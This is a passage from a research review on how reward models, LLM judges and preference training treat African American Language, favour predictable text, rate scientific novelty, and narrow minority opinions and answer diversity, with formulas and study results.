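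A reward model that responded only to meaning would have an average Δr of zero. The average differed from zero for eight of the ten models. Five scored the answer higher after the mainstream question and three after the AAL question. Pooled over the ten models, scores were higher with mainstream English for programming problems and higher with AAL for logic and planning problems, while mathematics showed no significant difference. All of these effects were small, with d at most 0.25.

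The scores also depended on the starting model. Ai2, a research institute, built one reward model on the base version of Llama 8B and another on the version trained to follow instructions. The first favoured mainstream English by 0.41 points, and the second favoured AAL by 0.19. So dialect changes the score even when the meaning and the answer stay the same, but not always in the same direction.

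A gap of this kind may not affect an assistant's behaviour at all. Preference training compares different answers to one prompt. If an AAL question lowers the score of every answer by the same amount c, the Bradley-Terry probability becomes

exp(r₁ − c) / ( exp(r₁ − c) + exp(r₂ − c) ) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) )

and nothing has changed. The same constant drops out of the formula for the fully trained assistant. An AAL question does harm only if it changes the gap between a good answer and a bad one. Yang scored only correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether this happens. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues does measure it, which makes their 4-point drop more relevant to AAL speakers despite the flawed rewrites.

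A model can rank answers less accurately in a language variety without being biased against that variety. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found this pattern across languages, using four language models to judge which answer is better. Presenting the items in Chinese, or in a mixture of Chinese and English, reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of their choices, and all four were most accurate in English. But when the two answers were translations of each other, the judges usually called a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese answer more often than the English one.

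Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Across five dialects, including AAL, the dialect-only items scored on average about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the mainstream-only items. This counts against the idea that reward models simply penalise dialect vocabulary. However, "Calculate" is an especially strange answer, so the difference may reflect the particular words in each list more than dialect.

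### Learning from AAL and reasoning in it

Reward models usually start out as language models, so some of their unevenness may come from pretraining. Yang measured how differently the two versions of a question would change a model if it trained on them. For each text x, the experiment computed the gradient of the log-perplexity,

g(x) = ∇_θ log PPL(x)

which gives the effect on perplexity of a small change in each of the model's parameters θ. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, to make the text easier to predict. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if two texts would push the parameters in the same direction and 0 if the directions have nothing in common.

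Across nine base models, the similarity between the two versions of the same question averaged 0.35, while the similarity between two different questions in mainstream English averaged 0.57. By this measure, changing the dialect altered the lesson more than changing the question did. Randomly dropping 15% of the characters from a mainstream question had about the same effect as changing the dialect, with a similarity of 0.36.

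The experiment does not establish Yang's conclusion that models learn less easily from equivalent dialect text than from unrelated mainstream text. A language model learns to predict exact words and spellings, which differ between dialects by definition. The unrelated questions also came from the same benchmark and share some stock wording, which probably raised their similarity. Comparing AAL questions with unrelated mainstream ones would have shown whether shared meaning brings the gradients any closer together. Still, the result makes it less safe to assume that a model learns to handle AAL from equivalent mainstream text.

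Yang also measured perplexity. The AAL version of a question typically had 1.65 times the perplexity of the mainstream version and was less predictable in 96% of pairs, so a perplexity filter would rank it lower.

One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It tends to split AAL into slightly more tokens, about 0.07 extra per word in a set of paired tweets. But making nine already trained assistants read one character at a time did not remove their extra uncertainty about AAL, and it did not consistently shrink the gap in correct answers, which widened in five models and narrowed in four. The tokenizer may still contribute, because the models had learned from text split in the usual way.

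The gap in correct answers persists in strong recent models. Yang tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and all 16 averages were 1.5 to 5.7 points lower on the AAL questions. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 91.1% of the mainstream questions correctly and 88.0% of the AAL ones, which means it made about a third more errors on the same problems when they were written in AAL.

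Unfamiliar spelling does not easily explain these losses. In a separate comparison, AAL lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. Testing with rule-made AAL also seems to underestimate the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites earlier work by Lin and others in which AAL written by people hurt reasoning considerably more than rule-made AAL. Reward scores in Mire and colleagues' study followed the opposite pattern, with large penalties for rule-made text and mixed results for human writing. This is another reason to suspect that the respellings inflated those penalties.

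### Whether an assistant should reply in AAL

Current models rarely use AAL unless someone asks for it. De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAL speakers and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write the next turn, 50 times for each excerpt. The instructions didn't mention dialect. Between 5.0% and 7.5% of the generated turns contained at least one of five AAL grammatical features, compared with 14% of the speakers' actual turns, though that figure is based on only 100 turns. Failure to recognise the dialect doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini with its reasoning mode on was the best of the models at identifying these features and used them least.

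*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar tendency in six open models. The researchers split tweets in AAL into an opening and a continuation, and had another model translate both into mainstream English. Even after an AAL opening, all six models gave the mainstream continuation a lower perplexity than the original. This may be partly because text from a language model is easy for other language models to predict. When the researchers asked the models to choose a continuation, Gemma 3 picked the AAL one 63% of the time, but only 43% of the time on a separate set of 2,000 pairs.

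The tendency can be changed. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity after AAL and after mainstream text, then added a small amount of that difference to the activity while the model ran. All six models then chose the AAL continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often, and in five of them the change had little effect on mainstream text. AAL speakers judged the altered model's continuation the better match for the dialect in 73% of comparisons and chose the unaltered model's in 10%.

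Many AAL speakers may not want an assistant to use AAL. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), 12 students who regularly use AAL rated chatbot conversations about subjects such as shopping, health and education. The chatbot that wrote in mainstream English got the best ratings on every measure, and its lead was especially clear for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. The chatbots with the heaviest dialect generally did worst. When the chatbots spoke, however, eight raters liked mainstream wording in an African American voice best. With that voice, a little AAL also made the chatbot seem warmer than the standard chatbot.

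The raters were small groups from one university, judging conversations they had not taken part in. More importantly, Finch and colleagues converted only the chatbot's side to AAL, so the raters saw a chatbot use AAL with someone who wrote or spoke mainstream English, which would be odd even if a person did it. The study is therefore weak evidence about how an AAL speaker would react to a reply in their own dialect.

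A larger experiment had similar results. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) asked 498 AAL speakers difficult questions about short videos. Participants could accept or refuse suggestions from two assistants, one using AAL and the other mainstream English. The analysis covered those who recognised the dialect. They accepted slightly more suggestions from the mainstream assistant (d = 0.12), trusted it somewhat more (d = 0.19) and preferred it overall (d = 0.44). Some found the AAL assistant relatable, and one said its answers "felt more like me talking". Others called it unnatural or felt that it mocked Black culture.

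The quality of the imitation could explain part of this reaction, since GPT-4 wrote the AAL phrases. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that AAL text from language models carried stereotypes about African Americans in an unusually cheerful tone. Better imitation seems possible, since Black Americans in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) rated text from models given suitable instructions and examples about as authentic as transcripts of real speech. But participants in that study mainly wanted to choose for themselves when a model uses AAL. They tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAL in informal ones.

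A reward model that favours replies in mainstream English may therefore match what many AAL speakers want from an assistant that gives them information. It would work poorly when someone wants help with a text message, a song or a character's dialogue in AAL, because a general penalty on AAL would push the assistant to rewrite their words in another variety. Users' preferences about the variety of the reply do not justify ranking answers less accurately when the question is in AAL.

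Tests of reward models so far provide little evidence about how they score replies to requests for AAL. Mire and colleagues used prompts that did not ask for any particular dialect, and the AAL answers were often less well written than the mainstream ones. A more useful test would ask for a reply in AAL and offer three candidates: one by an AAL speaker, one in mainstream English and one in exaggerated dialect. A good reward model should score the first highest, but these studies don't show whether any does.

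## Whether human raters and model judges prefer predictable text

Preference training will make unusual answers rarer, even when they are correct, if the people or models comparing answers tend to pick the more predictable of two equally good ones. Human raters seem to have this preference, though nobody has cleanly separated it from a liking for clear writing. Several model judges have it more strongly than people do. Model judges of scientific ideas err differently, by calling too many ideas novel.

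### Typicality bias in human ratings

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They took the idea from psychology, where experiments have found that people come to like things they see often and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. They write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

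Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref(y|x) is the probability a base model gives it, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The number α measures the bias and is zero if raters respond only to usefulness. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then measured each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models. The difference in log-probability predicted which answer raters had found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

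The effect is moderate. An answer one standard deviation less predictable than its rival wins about 41% of the time. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports α values of 0.46 and 0.49 across all 28,283 pairs, including those whose answers differ in correctness, after adjusting for correctness.

Another check used four other preference datasets and five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence of bias in people, because the check did not match answers for correctness and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets. The lowest figures came from summaries that people had compared. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, 51.6% is within the margin of error of 50%.

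### Sharpening

Even a moderate bias can narrow a model's answers considerably, because preference training multiplies it. Zhang and colleagues put their reward into the formula for the fully trained assistant, which multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The noise term cancels, and the α term becomes an extra factor of π_ref raised to the power α/β:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp( r_true(x,y)/β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

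If three answers are equally good, the starting model might give them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With no typicality bias, γ is 1 and training does not change these shares. If α equals β, γ is 2 and each probability is squared, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, or about 78%, 20% and 2% after scaling to add up to 100%. At a γ of 3, the shares are about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The answers stay in the same order, but the rarest one almost disappears even though it is as good as the others.

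The 10% answer keeps its original ratio to the 60% answer only if it is better, with an r_true higher by α · log 6, or about 1.8α. If α is 0.5, that is a gap of 0.9 points, enough for unbiased raters to choose it over the 60% answer in about 71% of comparisons.

The fitted values of α can't go directly into this formula because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Using 0.57 with a β of 0.1 would give a γ of 6.7, which would remove nearly all variety. For an answer of n tokens, the average is the total divided by n, so the exponent γ should be 1 + α/(nβ), which is only about 1.03 at 200 tokens.

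Even an exponent this close to 1 can have a large effect, because the total log-probabilities of long answers can be very far apart. The published odds ratios imply that a standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs was about 0.6 natural-log units per token. For two 200-token answers that far apart, the bias would multiply the odds of the more predictable one by exp(0.57 × 0.6 / 0.1), or about 30. The HelpSteer result therefore supports the direction of the effect and suggests it could be large, but it doesn't support a single value of γ for answers of every length.

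Actual training may also not reach this optimum, and other causes affect variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that mode collapse is not inevitable, and that fine-tuned models can also produce more variety than the target data has, depending on the model and the data. That result comes from training on example answers, not comparisons, so it doesn't contradict the formula, but it does limit how much of a model's behaviour typicality bias can explain.

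### Predictable text and better text

Zhang and colleagues held correctness constant, but r_true is supposed to include everything that makes an answer useful. Of two equally correct answers, one may be well organised and the other may ramble. If the organised one is more predictable to a base model, raters who choose it are responding to merit, and some of the bias estimated in the regression belongs in r_true. Also controlling for clarity, completeness and length would show how much.

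Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found out how hard the two are to separate. They wanted pairs of short stories by the same model that differed in predictability but not in quality, and tried three methods:

- They asked the model for a story it would consider improbable. The stories came out no less predictable, perhaps because the model resorted to apocalypses and hidden rooms.
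- They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often. This lowered predictability in 19 of 20 pairs, but one of the four stories they then read contradicted itself about whether a river existed.
- They looked for ordinary stories that happened to be less predictable. Two of the four they read scored 1 and 2 out of 5 for coherence.

In a blind comparison, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. The sample is too small to establish a general rule, and some pairs were chosen as extreme cases, but it does show that readers can prefer predictable text because it makes sense.

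Older experiments also show that people prefer more predictable text only up to a point. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated replies that ranged from very unlikely to very likely under a model, and their ratings rose with probability and then fell. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, found that highly rated text tends to be about as surprising as natural language is on average. A single positive α can't describe this rise and fall, but it may still work well enough for assistants' answers if most of them lie in the range where ratings rise.

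The HelpSteer result is also weak evidence of how raters treat unusual truths stated in plain prose. If two equally correct answers made the same ordinary points and raters preferred the one with more familiar wording, the regression would count that preference as typicality bias. A direct test would have people write a conventional and an unexpected solution to the same problem, equally clear and equally long, and show both to raters who can verify them.

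### Model judges and perplexity

Developers often replace human raters with language models, because a model can compare thousands of answers cheaply. These judges tend to favour their own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured this bias in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

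Wataoka and colleagues suspected that model judges favour text they find easy to predict. This would lead them to favour their own answers even when, like GPT-4, they had not been told which answers were theirs. For six open models, the researchers calculated the perplexity (how hard the model found the text to predict) of both answers in each pair and grouped the pairs by the difference. In each group, they compared how often the model chose an answer with how often people did. Four of the six models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Once perplexity was taken into account, whether the judge had written the answer made little difference for those four.

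The comparison with people is a better control for quality than matching on correctness, since the human votes reflect everything users noticed. But the judges may have responded to something that goes with perplexity, such as polish, rather than to perplexity itself. The six models were weak by today's standards, and Wataoka and colleagues couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference. In a follow-up, several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more than people did. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern in two narrower tasks, turning data into text and correcting grammar.

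Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a related effect among models from the same family. They had models from four open families make 9,312 comparisons of each other's answers, with no model judging its own text. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. These answers were also more predictable to same-family judges, which gave each token about twice the probability on average. Controlling for predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61%.

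Awuni and colleagues don't treat the 61% as a causal share, because whatever makes an answer predictable to a judge may also make it better by the judge's criteria. A larger and simpler problem is that reversing the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

More recent work has made self-preference look less important. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports that only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant after correcting for judges' poor performance on questions they can't answer themselves. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared when ten models rated sets of story constraints that carried no trace of anyone's writing style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that judges share a large preference for model-written text, with no detectable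 extra preference for their own.

A preference shared across judges would matter more to people who write unusually than each judge's preference for its own output does. Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which an answer is especially predictable. That should work when the judges favour different styles, but not when they all favour much the same one.

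More than half of the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested preferred African American Language to standard English when people had written both versions. Perplexity is evidently one of several influences on model judgments, because African American Language would always lose if perplexity alone decided them. A finding about chatbot answers in standard English may not apply to dialect.

### Judging before and after training

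Preference training might make the problem worse by teaching a model both to write predictably and to reward predictable writing when it serves as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The developers of each family released the base model, a copy fine-tuned on example answers, and a copy then trained with direct preference optimisation. OLMo-2 also has a copy from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

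Each copy wrote short stories for ten prompts. The other family's base model then measured how surprising the stories were, by log perplexity. Each copy also judged 200 pairs of the other family's stories. The table's right-hand column shows how the chance of picking a story as "better" changed for each extra unit of surprise, with length held constant. A negative number means the judge favoured predictable stories.

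| Model and stage | Surprise of its stories | Effect of surprise on its judgments, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | −5.7 |
| OLMo-2, example answers | 9.2% lower than base | −4.8 |
| OLMo-2, preferences | 7.0% lower | −6.4 |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | −6.9 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +2.4 |
| Zephyr, example answers | 24.9% lower than base | +2.3 |
| Zephyr, preferences | 24.0% lower | +7.6 |

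Training clearly changed the writing, and the perplexity of Zephyr's stories fell from about 8.2 to about 4.9 after the first stage. But the judging hardly moved in the predicted direction. The average pair of stories differed by only 0.3 to 0.45 units of surprise, and by the best estimate, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point.

The experiment used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out larger changes, up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 base model's preference was worth about 2.6 points on an average pair, so training could have doubled it without the experiment detecting the change. Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages, so a judge that favours later-stage writing would appear to favour predictable writing.

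These results don't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who measured how much fully trained judges favour predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much training after pretraining adds to this preference. A model could learn most of it in pretraining. The OLMo-2 base model, which had only been pretrained, was the only judge in the table with a statistically significant preference for predictable stories.

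Nearly all the drop in surprise in the table came from fine-tuning on example answers, before either family had trained on preferences. Preference training then very slightly raised the stories' surprise as measured by the outside model, although each family's fully trained model assigned them higher probability. Human typicality bias therefore can't be the direct cause of most of the narrowing in these two families, but it might be an indirect cause if the example answers came from assistants that had already been through preference training.

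Training damaged the judges in another way. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed and all five trained models failed. Most of the trained models picked whichever text came first. But Zephyr, after fine-tuning on example answers, chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, whereas a judge that strongly preferred predictable text would have chosen the story.

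### Judges of scientific ideas

Science is a harder case because a good idea may be valuable for being unexpected. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the scientist's willingness to pursue the idea.

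A hypothesis's rated probability of being true affected the scientists' willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as strongly as its novelty did, though novelty still counted in its favour. This probability is different from how predictable the hypothesis's wording is. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated such ideas as less novel. Preferring hypotheses that are likely to work is often reasonable when experiments are expensive, particularly in biology and medicine, where the scientists were most cautious.

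Bao and colleagues gave three model judges the same instructions and 1-to-9 scale. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any measure. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

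The judges also rated model-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, averaging 7.30 against 6.20 from DeepSeek-R1 and 6.67 against 4.36 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bao and colleagues found no support for such a gap in the scientists' ratings. The models rated novelty too generously and were poor at identifying it, which is not the same as a bias against it. Perplexity and counts of rare word sequences, which measure how improbable a text is, did no better. Both were close to chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel.

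Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that experts and model judges reached opposite conclusions when comparing research questions by the model GPT-5.5 with questions reconstructed from published papers. On 50 examples, two experts judged the published question less obvious in 78% and 56% of cases, while two model judges favoured GPT-5.5's question in 82% and 52%.

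The model judges' figures overstate their preference for GPT-5.5's questions, because GPT-5.5 had five attempts at each question and only its best one counted. Even a judge that scored those five and the published question at random, with no ties, would rank one of GPT-5.5's first 83% of the time. The experts avoided this problem by comparing a single GPT-5.5 question with the published one, though they agreed with each other in only 60% of cases. They complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and tied too closely to the background papers. Yet the published questions were closer to those papers by a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so experts can evidently find a question original even when it is close to earlier work.

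Style explains some of the judges' errors. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 600 scientific ideas in 15 ways. Some rewrites changed only the presentation, for example by adding grand claims, while others removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw. Model judges scored the sounder version higher in only 50.4% of comparisons. When the sound version was written plainly and the weak one in impressive language, they scored the sound one higher 55.4% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so judges that gave almost every idea the same score would do badly even if style had no effect on them. Adding a program that identified the style for the judge raised the two figures to 75.9% and 89.9%.

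The main danger for a correct but unexpected idea is that such judges will score it the same as many weaker ideas, rather than score it low. If a developer then keeps only the few highest-scoring ideas, small differences in presentation can decide which ones remain.

Better training data can improve the judges. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on the scientists' ratings, and it outperformed leading model judges by up to 27%. Its predictions matched the scientists' choices more closely than human reviewers usually agree with one another. But a reward model trained on which hypotheses scientists want to pursue would also learn their preference for safe and familiar ideas.

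## Minority opinions and stated confidence after preference training

People disagree about many questions without anyone being wrong. An assistant trained on their preferences may give nearly everyone the majority's answer, even if the raters don't especially like predictable text and the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly. Training after pretraining also tends to make a model more confident than its accuracy justifies. Researchers have measured both effects several times, but they disagree about how much variety models lose and which stage of training causes the loss.

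### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, worked out what standard preference training does to a divided opinion. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of preference training that uses a separate reward model.) Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. If the reward model captures this exactly, A's reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The formula for the fully trained assistant then gives

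odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

Here the odds of A are its probability divided by B's, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows how often the trained assistant would give A.

| Starting model gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% of the time | 95% | 98% | 99.998% |
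| 10% of the time | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |

Only the top left value matches the raters' preferences. With a weak penalty, B almost disappears even though 30% of raters prefer it. With a strong penalty, the assistant keeps much of the starting model's imbalance, which can hurt a majority too. In the bottom row at a β of 1, the answer most raters prefer appears only 21% of the time.

With no penalty, the best-scoring assistant gives only the majority's answer, even if the majority is just 51%. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of a minority's preference "preference collapse". To look for the conditions that produce it, they generated pairs of answers from two small models. The starting models nearly always gave one answer in a pair a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

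Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is part of the reason, because a longer text has a lower total probability. This weakens the link to opinions, because their pairs are exact texts and people can express one opinion in thousands of ways. A model could express a view often while almost never producing a particular paragraph in favour of it.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty so that training aims for the expression

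r(x,y) − log π(y|x)

to be as high as possible on average, where r is the reward and π(y|x) is the assistant's own probability of giving answer y to prompt x. The second term rewards the assistant for spreading its answers out. To see why this works, let π* be the distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r). The average then equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π*, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The best possible assistant therefore has exactly the distribution π*, and a 70/30 preference produces a 70/30 split whatever the starting model did. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty has this property, apart from variants with extra terms that don't affect the result.

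The plain form of the method produced unnatural text. Almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and the reward model does not score them reliably. The perplexity of one small model's answers rose to about 2,340, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to answers whose probability under the starting model is above a threshold, and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest. This restores fluency by making the method depend on typicality again. An opinion expressed in wording that is improbable under the starting model could fall below the threshold and lose the new term's protection.

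They tested this version on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B with a public dataset of human preferences. For pairs of answers, they measured the divergence between the assistant's probabilities and the reward model's. With β at 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. Llama's answers also became more than twice as long.

These figures suggest that the loss of minority opinions was not the main problem in this test. If an assistant merely exaggerates the reward model's preference between two answers, the divergence for that pair can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The average was 1.57, so the assistant must often have strongly favoured the lower-reward answer, perhaps because it was shorter. The test also compared assistants with a reward model rather than with a population of people.

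Because it uses the Bradley-Terry rule, preference matching also cannot distinguish a firmly divided group from one in which everyone mildly prefers A. In the second case, a matched assistant would give the answer everyone likes less in 30% of conversations.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different remedy. It attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the usual penalty counteracts but does not remove. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome, so that outcomes end up appearing in proportion to their rewards.

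### Hiding, mentioning and sampling a view

Suppose 70% of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre, and users ask three assistants whether the city should do so. The first always argues for the ban. The second gives the reasons on each side and says that most, but not all, residents support the ban. The third argues for the ban in 70% of conversations and against it in the other 30%.

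Only the first assistant hides the minority view from everyone. The third spreads its answers as the population's views are spread, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls distributional pluralism. But each user hears only one side and cannot tell that other users heard the opposite. The second assistant comes closer to Overton pluralism, which means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The paper also describes steerable pluralism, the ability to adopt a particular perspective faithfully.

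The second assistant is usually best for someone who wants advice, while a researcher simulating a survey needs the third. This affects how to read the evidence, because many tests of variety compare a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. The second assistant would give much the same balanced answer every time, so these tests could score it as badly as the first.

Counting the views in an answer also has problems. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) discusses OvertonScore, which other researchers developed in a study with 1,208 participants. It measures the share of acceptable perspectives that a response includes. The score always rises when an answer includes more views, but adding one group's view can lower another group's approval of the answer, and longer answers are harder to read. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can look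 more pluralistic by listing views that nobody supports. A good measure therefore needs to check validity as well as coverage, and the result will depend on who decides which views are defensible.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models to cover several views and testing them on 60 questions for which real users had written their opinions. A judge model predicts how well an answer would represent each user, on a scale of 1 to 5, so the test doesn't establish whether the users themselves would feel represented.

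When a question has a correct answer, there is a good case for giving everyone that answer, no matter how many people believe otherwise. Xiao and colleagues therefore want preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

Consistently giving the likelier answer improves accuracy even when the model is unsure. Suppose it correctly assigns a 70% chance of being right to one of two answers, and 30% to the other. Sampling answers in those proportions would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while always giving the likelier one would be right 70% of the time. The best policy is to give the likelier answer and state a confidence of about 70%. Developers still have to decide which questions are settled, and agreement among raters is not enough to show this, since raters can share a mistake.

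### The spread of opinions in surveys

A 2023 study by Santurkar and others, cited by Xiao and colleagues, compared models' answers with opinion surveys and found that models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of more than 99%. It also found that base models matched the surveys more closely than models with further training.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) separated a model's ability to imitate individual survey respondents from its ability to estimate how a population would answer, which earlier work had often confused. They tested three pairs of models, each with a base model and a version with later training, on 59 questions about the economy from a US survey. In the first task, the model answered many times in its own words as an individual respondent, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's four options. In the second, the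 model stated what share of people would choose each option. Both tasks covered the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

The table shows the average error, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the survey's. Giving each option an equal share would produce an error of 0.271.

| Model | Simulated answers: base | Simulated answers: after later training | Stated shares: base | Stated shares: after later training |
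|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Later training made the simulated answers so much less accurate that giving every answer an equal share would have been closer to the real results. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the trained models roughly doubled them, so a trained model asked to play a Republican tends to produce a caricature.

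Two of the three trained models nevertheless gave more accurate shares than their base versions, and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an error of only 0.142. So a model can report roughly how opinion divides without reproducing that division when it answers as an individual. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to mention minority views with due weight, because the necessary information is still in the model after training.

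The base models were not especially good simulators either. By the measure in the table, they beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons, though they did so in 20 when near misses on the answer scale counted as smaller errors. The survey dates from 2019 and covers only economic opinion. The developers of the strongest models do not release base versions, so the same comparison cannot be made for those models.

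Some of the spread of opinion can be restored without retraining. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method in which a model predicts how opinion divides, using model-written personas and their perspectives. On two sets of questions, the method reduced the error of four models by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with an earlier method of the same kind.

### Variety in open-ended answers

Most requests to an assistant, unlike survey questions, don't come with a fixed list of answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as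 similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for metaphors about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

Users can't escape this kind of repetition by switching to another assistant. But Jiang and colleagues' only baseline was pairs of answers to different requests, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. That baseline is weak because any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will be more similar than that.

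Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison by taking pairs of answers from the original study's data that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. An effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that its comparison only indicates the scale and isn't a matched baseline.

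The metaphor of time as a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of those from 43 models in the original study. Time produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a human sample to show how often people would choose this metaphor today. Schaeffer and colleagues started to collect one online but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

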